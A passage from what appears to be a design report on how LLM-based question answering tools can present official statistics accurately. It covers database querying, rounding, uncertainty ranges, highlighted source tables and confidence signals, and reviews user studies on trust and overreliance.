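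The IMF's StatGPT does not use the LLM to generate figures. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, say that the LLM turns the user's request into a structured query and the official database returns the published figure. They say that this retrieves the exact figure "every time", which is plausible for the copying step, but the LLM can still write a query for the wrong data. EPAM, the software company that developed StatGPT with the IMF, reports that more than 100 people from statistical organisations evaluated version 2.0 on eight datasets, but published accuracy rates are harder to find.

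Later tests of similar systems suggest that writing the right query is the hard part. When Lageweg and colleagues gave models the correct Dutch tables, the best one, GPT 6 Sol, selected exactly the right data for 70% of the questions. No model got more than 16% of its answers completely right, but another 17% to 53%, depending on the model and language, contained all the right values and usually failed only because their columns differed from the expected ones.

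*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) tested a system that queries a database of clinical trial patients. The system answered correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% for ChatGPT without the database. The test used only 25 different questions, each asked five times, so the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 83%. It was right only 30% of the time when asked to compare groups.

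A narrower database can make the task much easier. *SANE Schema-aware Natural-language Evaluation of Biological Data* (2026) reports 97.2% accuracy on 572 queries to a specialised biological database. The researchers generated these queries from the design of the experiments and left ambiguous questions for future work. A public body might get similar results by starting with a few well-described tables and declining to answer questions about anything else, but its users' questions will be much vaguer.

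**What a database query does to each type of error**

| Type of error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Fabricated figure | Removed, if a program copies the result into the reply |
| Faulty arithmetic | Removed, if the database does the calculation and the query is right |
| Old year | Less likely, but the query can still select an old year |
| Wrong row or wrong place | Remains |
| Wrong unit | Removed only if the program copies the unit too |
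| Points confused with percent | Remains if an LLM writes the sentence |
| Unwarranted digits | Remains unless the program rounds the result |
| False figure accepted | Remains unless the system also checks the user's figure |

For Region North, the database would stop the system from inventing 5.6%, but a query for the wrong age group would still return 12.9%. That number would match its cell and reappear each time the query ran, so checking the cell and repeating the query would no longer separate right answers from most of the wrong ones. A team that switches to a database therefore needs to repeat its calibration test.

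## Writing the number: definition, date, rounding and range

Even when the query finds the right cell, the 5.2% in it is a survey estimate with a plausible range of 4.6% to 5.8%. A statistician who looked the rate up by hand would face the same uncertainty.

A range doesn't cover the chance that the system chose the wrong figure. A system that picked the youth rate by mistake could print a correct range around 12.9%, nowhere near the 5.2% the user wanted. Users who see "5.2% (4.6% to 5.8%)" in a chat window may think the range includes the chance that the chatbot chose the wrong figure.

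Humpherson, in *Why communicating uncertainty is a constant challenge for statisticians*, distinguishes specific uncertainty, where an estimate is only approximate, from contextual uncertainty, where a number may not mean what users think it means. A range helps with specific uncertainty, and a clear definition helps with contextual uncertainty.

### A sentence that users can check

"The unemployment rate in Region North is 5.2%" gives the user very little to check. A better answer is "Unemployment in Region North was 5.2% (survey range 4.6% to 5.8%) in 2025 among people aged 16 and over, according to the statistics office." This sentence has 24 words, and the Government Analysis Function's *Writing about data* (2025) recommends that UK government analysts limit sentences to about 25.

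| Element | What it can help a reader catch |
|---|---|
| Region North | A figure for a neighbouring region |
| Aged 16 and over | The youth rate |
| 2025 | Last year's rate |
| The statistics office | A made-up figure, if the reader looks it up |
| Survey range 4.6% to 5.8% | Digits that the survey can't support |

These labels help only if they describe the cell the system used. An LLM that writes them from the user's question could attach "aged 16 and over" to 12.9%, which would make the mistake harder to spot. It is safer for a program to copy the place, year and age group from the same row as the number. The wrong answer would then read "12.9% in 2025 among people aged 16 to 24", and a user who wanted the overall rate would have a fair chance of noticing. In the car comparison, a label such as "with the rear seats up" might also have helped.

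An answer sometimes needs a second sentence to define the number. Suppose Region North has 1.5 million adults. Someone who applies the 5.2% unemployment rate to all of them will conclude that 78,000 people are unemployed, when the figure in the table is 48,000. The system can prevent this by adding that the rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one.

If the office expects to revise a figure, the answer should also call it provisional. *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (Government Statistical Service, 2018), a guide for UK government statisticians, recommends that word and includes a sentence that is a good model of a complete answer. The sentence gives the transport department's final estimate of how many people died on Great Britain's roads in 2016 in crashes involving a driver or rider who had drunk more than the legal limit. The central figure is 230,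 and the range is 220 to 250.

### Whether unemployment really rose

Region North's rate went from 4.7% in 2024 to 5.2% in 2025, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.6 points. If the office drew a separate sample each year, the margin for the difference between them is

√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 points

The measured rise is 0.5 points, so the plausible values run from a fall of about 0.35 points to a rise of about 1.35. If the true rate hadn't changed at all, two surveys like these would still differ by half a point or more about one time in four. (Many labour surveys interview some of the same people again, which usually makes this margin smaller. If the office publishes its own margin for the change, the system should use that.)

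Real news stories have the same problem. In October 2019, BBC News reported that UK unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. The range around the new figure was 3.7% to 4.1%, according to van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

The Government Statistical Service suggests phrases like "broadly stable" when a change is within the survey's error. For Region North, that phrase might understate the possible change, since a rise of more than a percentage point is still plausible. A system could answer, "The estimate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, but the difference is small enough to be chance." This is also more useful than just saying "exercise caution", which the guide advises against because it doesn't help readers understand what they can do with the numbers.

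### How many digits to give

A system should never give more digits than its source does, and sometimes it should give fewer. One workable rule is to drop the last digit if the margin of error is at least ten times that digit's unit. If the figure is 5.23% and the margin is 0.6 percentage points, the system drops the second decimal, because 0.6 is 60 times 0.01, but keeps the first, because 0.6 is only six times 0.1. Under this rule, rounding never moves a figure by more than half its margin of error.

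The same rule works for large numbers. An official estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK had a margin of about 71,000, so a system could write "1.48 million". Under the European Commission's slightly stricter rounding advice, two significant digits are generally enough in running text, so the estimate would become 1.5 million and 5.2% would stay the same.

Rounding can also remove the information the user asked for. Online Journalism Blog's *How to (not) write about numbers* (2025) recommends dropping most decimals but keeping them in a comparison such as 3.5% against 3.2%, because 4% against 3% would exaggerate the difference. In Region North, rounding to whole numbers would hide the change, since 4.7% and 5.2% both become 5%. The system should also calculate before it rounds, as the UK government document *Rounding policy* sets out for percentages.

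Rounding can hide whether a figure is above a threshold. "About 5%" is useless to a charity that can apply for a grant only if unemployment is above 5%. The European Commission advises using unrounded figures to judge whether a country has met a target. The range could mislead the charity too, because it includes rates below 5%. If the grant's rules refer to the published rate, the region qualifies at 5.2%, whatever the true rate is.

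Figures set by law need no rounding and no range. A £20,000 tax-free savings allowance is exactly £20,000 for the year in question, and someone who reads that an £82.50 fee is "about £80" may pay too little. The system should say "The fee is £82.50" without adding that the figure is certain. In nine studies with 2,784 people, Teigen and Juanchich, in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found that people often trusted a statement less when it came with a claim of certainty. Some also took a "certain" number to be a minimum.

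### What people remember from round numbers

The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives another reason to round. They showed 1,047 people three short news extracts with two important numbers in each. Half saw precise numbers, such as 28,752 students admitted out of 41,282 applicants, and the rest saw rounded ones, such as 30,000 out of 40,000. Everyone then had to recall the numbers and use them from memory, for example to estimate the percentage of applicants admitted.

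The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the precise value, even for people who had seen only the round one. Readers of round numbers got 68% of the recall questions right, compared with 49% for readers of precise numbers. The gap was wider on the estimates, at 60% compared with 27%. Many of the largest errors came from people who remembered the wrong number of digits and turned 40,108 into 4,000 or 400,000.

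The researchers adjusted the numbers so that rounding never changed one by more than 10%. Rounding 1.4 million to 1 million changes it by 29%, and the advantage of rounding might disappear. The numbers also had four to six digits, whereas "5.2%" is already easy to remember, so the finding matters more for populations and budgets than for most percentages. It also matters less for users who copy a figure straight into a form.

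Two further surveys asked people how much rounding they would accept. When large numbers included the word "million" or "billion", rounding to two or three leading digits was acceptable in about 80% of ratings. When the same numbers were written only in digits, people wanted more precision, and for ten-digit numbers the minimum they accepted rose from about two leading digits to four. A system can probably round further without annoying users if it writes "1.5 million" rather than "1,500,000".

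### What ranges do to trust

Organisations sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether it does. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others saw a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

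**Average trust ratings, out of 7**

| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with the vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as more uncertain but had little effect on their trust in it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by one point. When the researchers combined their first four experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55.

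In a test of seven ways to express uncertainty about unemployment, giving a range beside the central figure didn't detectably reduce trust, but giving a range alone or writing "±99,000" did. The word "estimated" had no effect, because people who read it saw the number as no more uncertain than people who didn't. This result counts against the Government Statistical Service's advice to use words like "estimates" to signal uncertainty.

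The results also held outside the laboratory. With the BBC's cooperation, the researchers randomly showed readers different versions of the 2019 article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" rated the figure as slightly more uncertain than those who saw "3.9%", but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much.

In a larger test, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a statistic about COVID-19 hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of 7 and had no reliable effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered both slightly.

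It is less clear that people use the information in a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range's width, people saw the figure as about equally uncertain. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, adding a range of 439 to 698 to a figure of 555 deaths a day didn't make people see the figure as more uncertain. Someone who doesn't follow unemployment statistics may not know whether 0.6 points is a lot, so the system should explain what the range means for the question, as in "small enough to be chance".

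These experiments measured ratings of news-style texts, not decisions based on a chatbot's answers. They are good evidence that giving a range will do little damage to trust. A builder would have to run a user test to find out whether it leads to better decisions.

### Finer estimates and ranges for gig drivers

One field study followed people making real decisions. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The drivers used it on up to seven days, and each saw one of four displays, all of which included hourly estimates.

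The researchers expected finer estimates to increase trust and reliance. They expected ranges to reduce both, because ranges show how far off an estimate could be.

| Display | Trust before use, out of 5 | Reliance score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the week | 3.34 | 0.32 |
| Average for each day | 3.63 | 0.60 |
| Average with low and high estimates | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| The same range with more cautious wording | 3.37 | 0.59 |

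Ranges increased trust at the start, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Daily averages increased reliance, as predicted, but had no reliable effect on trust. The cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, cancelled the increase in trust from ranges. Yet drivers who saw the cautious wording relied on the tool more than those who saw only the weekly average.

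By the end, the four groups' trust scores no longer differed detectably. The groups were small, and only 33 drivers completed all seven days. A driver counted as "relying" on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then filled in the next day's survey. This is closer to continuing to use a product than to accepting a wrong answer, so the scores can't show whether a display made drivers more careful.

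The interviews suggest that people shown a range may focus on its optimistic end, a risk that the scores don't measure. Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges, three said they had focused to some extent on the optimistic figure. One of them lost trust in the tool largely because the pessimistic figure seemed too low. A person who reads that a benefit pays "£40 to £120 a week" might likewise budget for £120. A range is better suited to uncertainty that the user can't remove, such as a survey's margin of error, than to an amount that depends on personal details.

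### The exact figure, one step away

Rounding makes numbers less useful to experts. An economist who combines rates from 20 regions needs the unrounded values, because small rounding errors can add up. Nguyen and colleagues accept that heavy rounding doesn't suit detailed budgets or scientific articles under review.

In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 experienced data users work with two versions of Wikipedia's page-view counts. For privacy, the publisher had rounded one version up to the next 100 and added random noise with known properties to the other. Participants understood the rounding more easily than the noise, but they found it harder to work out how uncertain their results were with the rounded counts.

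In that case, the publisher was withholding the exact counts. A question answering system that rounds a published statistic can still offer the original figure through a link or a follow-up question such as "What is the exact figure?" Research for the UK's statistics regulator supports this. Some participants wanted more detail and others felt overwhelmed, so the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What would support people to use official statistics to make personal decisions?* recommends giving a summary first, with more detailed data for those who want it.

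Most users won't follow the link, since people rarely click on the sources beside an AI answer. The answer itself therefore has to include anything that could change an ordinary user's decision, such as the year, the age group or a nearby threshold. The extra decimals, sample size and revision history can go behind the link.

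## Showing the table the number came from

A user who follows a link to the source still has to find the figure, and one page of a statistics office's website may hold dozens of tables. A question answering system that queries a database has a record of the cell it used, so it can display that cell directly. How much of the source table to show depends on which mistakes users should be able to catch.

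### Four levels of support

An answer can come with a link, a quoted excerpt, the source table with the relevant cell and its headings highlighted, or that table plus the calculation. Suppose someone asks for the unemployment rate in Region North and the system wrongly gives the youth rate, 12.9%.

If the answer gives only a link, the user sees 12.9% and the name of the statistics office, and neither looks wrong. They can judge little more than whether they have heard of the publisher. To catch the error, they have to open the page, find the table and notice that 12.9% is the figure for people aged 16 to 24.

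Suppose the source says, "Among people aged 16 to 24, the rate was 12.9% in 2025." If the excerpt starts at "the rate was 12.9%", the user can't see which age group the number describes. A program should therefore copy whole sentences and confirm that they appear word for word in the source.

A highlighted table also shows figures that the system didn't choose. Bold type stands for the highlighting here:

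**Unemployment in Region North (invented data)**

| Year | Ages | **Unemployment rate** |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 and over | 5.2% |
| **2025** | **16 to 24** | **12.9%** |
| 2024 | 16 and over | 4.7% |

The right answer is one row above the wrong one, so a user who glances at the table has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

Showing the calculation matters only when the system has computed its answer. If the user asks how much unemployment has gone up since 2024, the system can highlight both rates in the table and print "5.2% − 4.7% = 0.5 percentage points" below its reply. A reply that claimed a rise of 0.7 points would contradict that calculation.

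**Errors a careful non-expert could catch**

| Error | Link | Excerpt | Highlighted table | Table and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong row (12.9%) | After opening it | If it includes the age group | Yes | Yes |
| Old year (4.7%) | After opening it | If it includes the year | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong place (6.1%) | After opening it | If it names the place | Yes, from the title | Yes |
| Wrong unit ("48 people") | After opening it | If it includes "thousand" | Yes, from the heading | Yes |
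| Fabricated figure (5.6%) | After a long search | Yes, nothing matches | Yes, nothing matches | Yes |
| Faulty arithmetic (0.7 points) | By finding both rates and subtracting | By subtracting, if both rates are there | By subtracting | Yes |
| Points confused with percent ("0.5%") | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | If the calculation includes the unit |

None of this helps if the published table is itself wrong. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) defines the cells that matter in that case as

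C = E ∩ D

where E is the set of cells with errors that a person can verify, D is the set of cells that can affect the answer, and C, the "critical cells", are those in both sets. If the office had misprinted the 2024 rate as 4.1%, a question about 2025 would have no critical cell. A question about the rise would have one, and the system would show a flawless calculation with the wrong result, 1.1 points.

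### What links do to trust

The table of errors describes what a careful person could notice. Experiments suggest that people usually notice less, but most of those experiments tested only links.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, randomly divided 4,927 US adults into six groups of roughly 800. Everyone read the answers Google's AI gave to the same nine queries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, and the others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. The researchers presented the answers to one group as ordinary search results that AI had not written. The other five groups knew the answers came from AI, and four of those saw something extra, such as links. People rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

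**Trust compared with plain AI text, in points on a 7-point scale**

| What the group saw | Difference |
|---|---|
| The same text as an ordinary search result | +0.04 |
| AI text with links | +0.09 |
| AI text with coloured highlighting of uncertainty | −0.16 |
| AI text with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 |
| AI text with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 |

People trusted the text slightly less when they knew that AI had written it, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that reshuffled the groups at random (p = 0.272). The difference in people's willingness to share the text with a friend was larger, at 0.14 points, and was statistically significant in the same test.

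The effect of links on trust was also small, but it was more reliable, and it was stronger among people without a college degree. For seven of the queries, Li and Aral randomly replaced one link in some of the answers with either a broken link (five queries) or a link to an irrelevant page (two queries). Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. Since they changed only one link per answer, the result doesn't show how people would react if every link failed.

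The other two queries were unsuitable for this comparison because Google's citations were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation. The answer about vaccines recommended a booster for ages 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. Software that only tests whether links open would miss errors like these. The errors are consistent with the audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews.

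The highlighting marked doubtful statements in orange and, in some answers, well-supported ones in green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no participant saw green alone. If about half of the group's answers had only orange, those answers account for nearly all of the 0.16-point drop in trust, and using both colours had almost no effect on it.

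The study has two other limitations when applied to a tool that reports statistics. It measured people's trust in the answers and willingness to share them, but not whether they acted on wrong ones, and none of the answers came with a table.

### Whether sources reduce overreliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly by giving 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented LLM called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The replies included three links, an explanation, both or neither.

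**Share of people whose final answer matched Theta's**

| Reply came with | Theta was wrong | Theta was right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

(People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Links reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points when there was no explanation and by about 6 when there was one. They also led people to accept more of the right answers, which a general warning is unlikely to do. If the 10-point reduction carried over to a tool with 4,000 wrong answers in 100,000, links would prevent about 400 people from being misled. Lowering the error rate from 4% to 3.5% would prevent about as many.

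Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no source in any of the four tasks that had links. People opened at least one source in about a quarter of those tasks. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people talked through their thinking on a video call and clicked 64% of the time. Both rates are far higher than the 1% of visits that Chapekis and colleagues recorded for AI Overviews, so a builder who watches people use a prototype will probably overestimate how often the public checks sources.

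Opening a source didn't always help, either, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them. One set of links for the Brazil question led to pages about Brazil and a page about South America, so a user had to find two populations and divide one by the other. Showing users a highlighted table and the calculation would spare them both steps.

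Links also made people more confident in their own answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although most of the answers were still wrong.

The experiment also provides some unplanned evidence about showing the working. One of Theta's wrong replies was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it listed, about 213 million and 430 million, put the share at about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted their own answers like this. People still accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the wrong explanation was consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of the gap. Showing a calculation will help users catch some errors, but a builder can't expect most users to follow it.

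### Real data beside a doubtful claim

Data can also make a weak answer more convincing. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2021) showed 200 people a system that answered questions like "Why is the poverty rate in Mississippi so high?" Some of its answers were reasonable, such as low employment, but others were not, such as the claim that a low rate of deaths in car crashes leads to high maths scores. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw a scatterplot of real data for the US states, in which the two measures in each claim were strongly correlated. In states with lower employment, for example, poverty tended to be higher.

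**Average agreement, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree)**

| Type of claim | Claim only | Claim with scatterplot |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable | −1.44 | −0.47 |
| Hard to judge | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Reasonable | 1.95 | 2.04 |

People found the scatterplot most persuasive when they had the most reason to be sceptical. Its data were real, but they showed only that two measures were related, not that one caused the other.

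Another version added a description of the relationship and a warning that correlation is not causation. Agreement with reasonable claims fell to 1.65, clearly lower than in the versions with a scatterplot and no warning, but agreement with unreasonable claims was −0.55, about the same as with the scatterplot alone. In a second experiment with another 200 people, all the claims were reasonable, and neither the scatterplot nor the warning had a detectable effect.

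These were "why" questions with charts, so the numbers don't transfer to a table of unemployment rates, but the risk probably does. A highlighted 12.9% in an official table is also genuine data, and seeing it may make the wrong answer more believable to a user who doesn't read the row heading.

### Highlighted cells, tables and charts

No published experiment seems to have tested whether highlighting the source cell stops members of the public from accepting a wrong number from an LLM, and recent work on tables mostly tests models rather than readers.

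The closest study with non-experts, *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018), predates today's chatbots. It describes a system that turned a question into several possible database queries. For each query, the system displayed a plain sentence describing it and a table with the relevant cells highlighted. When the question was how many more ships sank in Lake Huron than in Lake Erie, one wrong query compared Huron with Lake Superior, and the highlighting made the mistake visible.

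The researchers asked 35 online workers to pick the correct query from seven or say that none was correct, and the workers succeeded 78.4% of the time. In a separate comparison, ten people saw the sentences and the highlighted tables, and another ten saw only the sentences. Highlighting cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes, but the two groups were equally accurate.

For a builder, a sentence such as "This is the 2025 rate for people aged 16 to 24" may therefore matter as much as the highlighting. The workers also had an advantage over ordinary users. Their task was to compare seven queries, so they knew that most of what they saw was wrong.

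Highlighting can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer when they see only one answer. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged LLM answers to maths and reading problems, with or without highlights on the key facts. Students who saw highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. They recognised more of the right answers (84% against 79%) but fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%). The highlights were in text written by a model, not in a published table, so highlighting a table cell may work differently. Builders should test the effect of highlighted cells before assuming that they make users more careful.

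Whether to show a table or a chart depends on the question. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Says Otherwise*, had 20 graduate students check claims against either tables or charts. Students took an average of 7.9 seconds with charts and 15.0 with tables, and their accuracy was nearly the same (90.8% and 89.6%). Charts saved the most effort on trends and other patterns across many values. For differences, proportions, sums and averages, the gap in time was small enough to be due to chance. Some students preferred tables for checking a single number because they knew where to look. These results suggest showing a table for "What is the unemployment rate?" and a line chart for "Has unemployment been rising?"

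Nineteen of the 20 students also said that labels showing which filters the system had applied, such as a year or a group, made them more confident that it had found the right data. One said they paid less attention to the labels once they trusted the system. All 20 said they hadn't examined the marks for individual values, yet 15 said they would feel less confident without them, which suggests that displaying data can reassure people who don't read it. The researchers warn that their results apply mainly to people who are used to working with data. The study also always displayed the right data, so it didn't test whether anyone would notice the wrong row.

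### How a source display can fail

The hardest case is when the system shows the right table but highlights the wrong row, because everything on the screen is genuine. The display needs to keep the most likely alternative row visible, which for Region North is the row for everyone aged 16 and over.

An outdated source can look just as official as a current one. If the system has stored last year's edition of the table, the statistics office's name is still at the top, and the highlighted 4.7% is correct for 2024, the newest year shown. A publication date helps only users who know when the next edition was due. The system can find this out more easily than users can, so it should check for a newer edition itself.

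Some tables, like the widest ones in the Dutch benchmark, are too large to read, so the system has to cut them down. A good rule is to keep the chosen cell and those that differ from it by one label, because keeping only the chosen row would hide the evidence of a mistake. If a table has four labels (say, year, region, age and sex) with ten values each, it has 10,000 cells, but only 36 of them differ from the chosen cell by one label. On a phone, the system could show just the total for each label, or the latest value for year, which adds at most four cells. Fu and colleagues similarly recommend showing the key information first and the context on request.

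Some users never open the table. Displaying a small table beneath the answer by default removes the click, but people may scroll past it, so it can't replace the labels in the answer sentence itself.

### Checks to run before the table appears

People seem to trust answers with bad links about as much as answers with good ones, so a builder can't rely on users to report faulty sources and needs software to find them first.

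The highlighting should come from the saved query, not from an LLM that looks for the cell afterwards. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, then asked which cells supported the answer. On average, small open models named the right cells 34% of the time when the table was an image and 26% when it was formatted text. With JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. In the formatted text, they found the right row 72% of the time but the right column only 30%. The larger models behind most public tools probably do better, but a saved cell reference avoids the problem.

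A program can then run these checks:

1. Open the link and confirm that the page still has the version of the table that the system used.
2. Compare the number in the answer with the highlighted cell, allowing only for the system's rounding rule.
3. Compare the place, year, group and unit in the answer with the cell's headings.
4. Compare the headings with the question. If the user named no age group, the cell should come from the row for all ages.
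5. Look for a newer edition of the table and, unless the user asked for a particular year, for a later year in the same table.
6. Redo any calculation from the displayed cells and check whether the answer should be in percent or percentage points.
7. Look for signs of error in the cells that affect the answer.
8. Display the table at phone size and confirm that the cell and its headings fit on the screen together.

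Only the comparison with the question would catch the 12.9%, which passes all the other checks. This comparison can still fail, because software has to work out what the user meant. For example, someone who asks about "my son, who has just left school" wants the youth rate but doesn't name an age group.

The program can look for errors in the source by testing whether related cells agree. Region North's 48,000 unemployed people and 5.2% unemployment rate imply a labour force of about 923,000. If the office gives the labour force as 9.2 million, one of the three figures is probably wrong or in a different unit. The program needs to test only the cells that could change the answer, so the check stays manageable even for a huge table.

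If a second model also checks the choice of cell, it should get the table without highlighting. *HighlightBench* (2026) found that when a model read tables with visual markings, it often answered with a marked value even when that value was wrong. A checker given the table with 12.9% highlighted may simply accept that figure.

The system's response to a failed check should depend on the fault. If the number, its headings or its edition don't match, the system should withhold the number. If the table just doesn't fit on a phone, the system can leave it out and keep the sentence that states the number with its year, place and age group. If the link is broken but the system has a saved copy of the current table, it can show that copy with the date it was saved.

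## Showing how confident the system is

A figure can pass most of these checks and still be only probably right. If the system can't determine whether the user wanted the overall or the youth unemployment rate, it can give its best guess with a confidence signal, which is anything on the screen that shows how likely the answer is to be right.

A confidence signal makes sense only for figures that are worth giving. In the invented calibration test, only 72% of the least certain answers were right, but they were still worth giving when a wrong answer did just twice as much harm as a right answer did good. Users would benefit from knowing that more than a quarter of those figures are wrong.

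### Four forms a signal can take

Suppose the system answers "12.9%" to a question about Region North and estimates that this has a 72% chance of being right.

| Form | What the user might see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | "12.9%" on a red background | Users may think red means the rate is bad, and some people can't tell red from green |
| Label | "Low confidence" | Users don't know how low |
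| Percentage | "12.9% (72% confident)" | Two percentages side by side are easy to mix up |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be 12.9%" | People differ on how much doubt "not sure" expresses |

Colour can mark a single number in a long reply, while a label or percentage usually applies to the whole answer. Most experiments compare one type of confidence signal with no signal, so they are better evidence of whether a type can work than of which type works best.

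### Colouring the doubtful figure

The most encouraging result comes from the second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. Participants compared cars as in the first experiment, but this time all 120 had the LLM-based tool. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements in red, and a third saw doubtful measurements in red and the rest in green. The first two tasks were easy, and the third involved the Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the tool often got wrong.

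The colours came from token probabilities. A measurement was red if the model had given its number a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. For numbers above 1, only the digits before the decimal point counted, so the colour of 47.2 depended only on the probability of the 47. A tool that applied this rule to unemployment rates would ignore the model's uncertainty about whether the rate was 5.2% or 5.7%. The researchers used GPT-3, an older model than in the first experiment, because GPT-3.5 didn't provide these probabilities.

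| | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice on the 4Runner task | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Reliability rating, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both colour schemes roughly doubled the share of right choices. The differences in ratings could be due to chance, although two came close to the usual significance threshold (p = .06). With about 40 people per group, the gap between 58% and 53% is too small to help decide whether to add green.

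The colours worked mainly by leading people to ask again. On the 4Runner task, 31 people who saw colours began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, and 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question. On the previous task, where the first answer was right, only 5 of 24 did. In the group without colours, 19 people began the same way on both tasks, and only two asked a useful follow-up. The red marks therefore prompted many useful checks and few unnecessary ones, but about half of the people who needed to check didn't.

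The researchers had arranged for the red marks, which showed low confidence, to appear when the model was likely to be wrong. In a hidden instruction, they gave the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one in the third task, so people who asked again could get the right measurement.

A real tool guarantees neither of these things. Token probabilities can be high for a figure from the wrong column, so the tool might show the youth rate in green and give the same figure when asked again. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to a well-placed warning, but it doesn't show that warnings based on token probabilities will appear in the right place.

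### Colour on every word

Colouring can also make people agree more with an LLM. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US adults, nearly all graduates, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with an LLM's answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow the links in each answer or search Google.

One group saw no uncertainty signal. A second saw a bar showing the LLM's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw words shaded in red, with darker red for lower token probabilities.

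**Estimated share of answers that people accepted**

| Signal | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% |
| A score for each step | 51.9% | 82.0% |
| Shading on each word | 57.3% | 88.6% |

Overall, people who saw shaded words agreed with the LLM 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no signal. They seem to have accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. None of the signals improved people's accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no signal, a difference that could be due to chance.

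People who saw the diagram clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a signal, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the scores instead of checking.

The researchers had left the LLM's confidence uncorrected to match what current tools might show, and LLMs are often overconfident. Participants may have thought that unshaded words in a wrong answer had been verified. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the answers right.

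Shading doesn't always increase agreement. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier research in which word-level signals reduced overreliance. However, the signals often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell when to rely on the LLM. A tool that gives one figure can avoid much of this difficulty because it has only a few words and numbers to mark.

### Hedging in words

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedged replies to similar medical questions. Each of the 404 participants answered eight questions and could use any source. Most also saw replies from an invented AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw the same replies without hedges.

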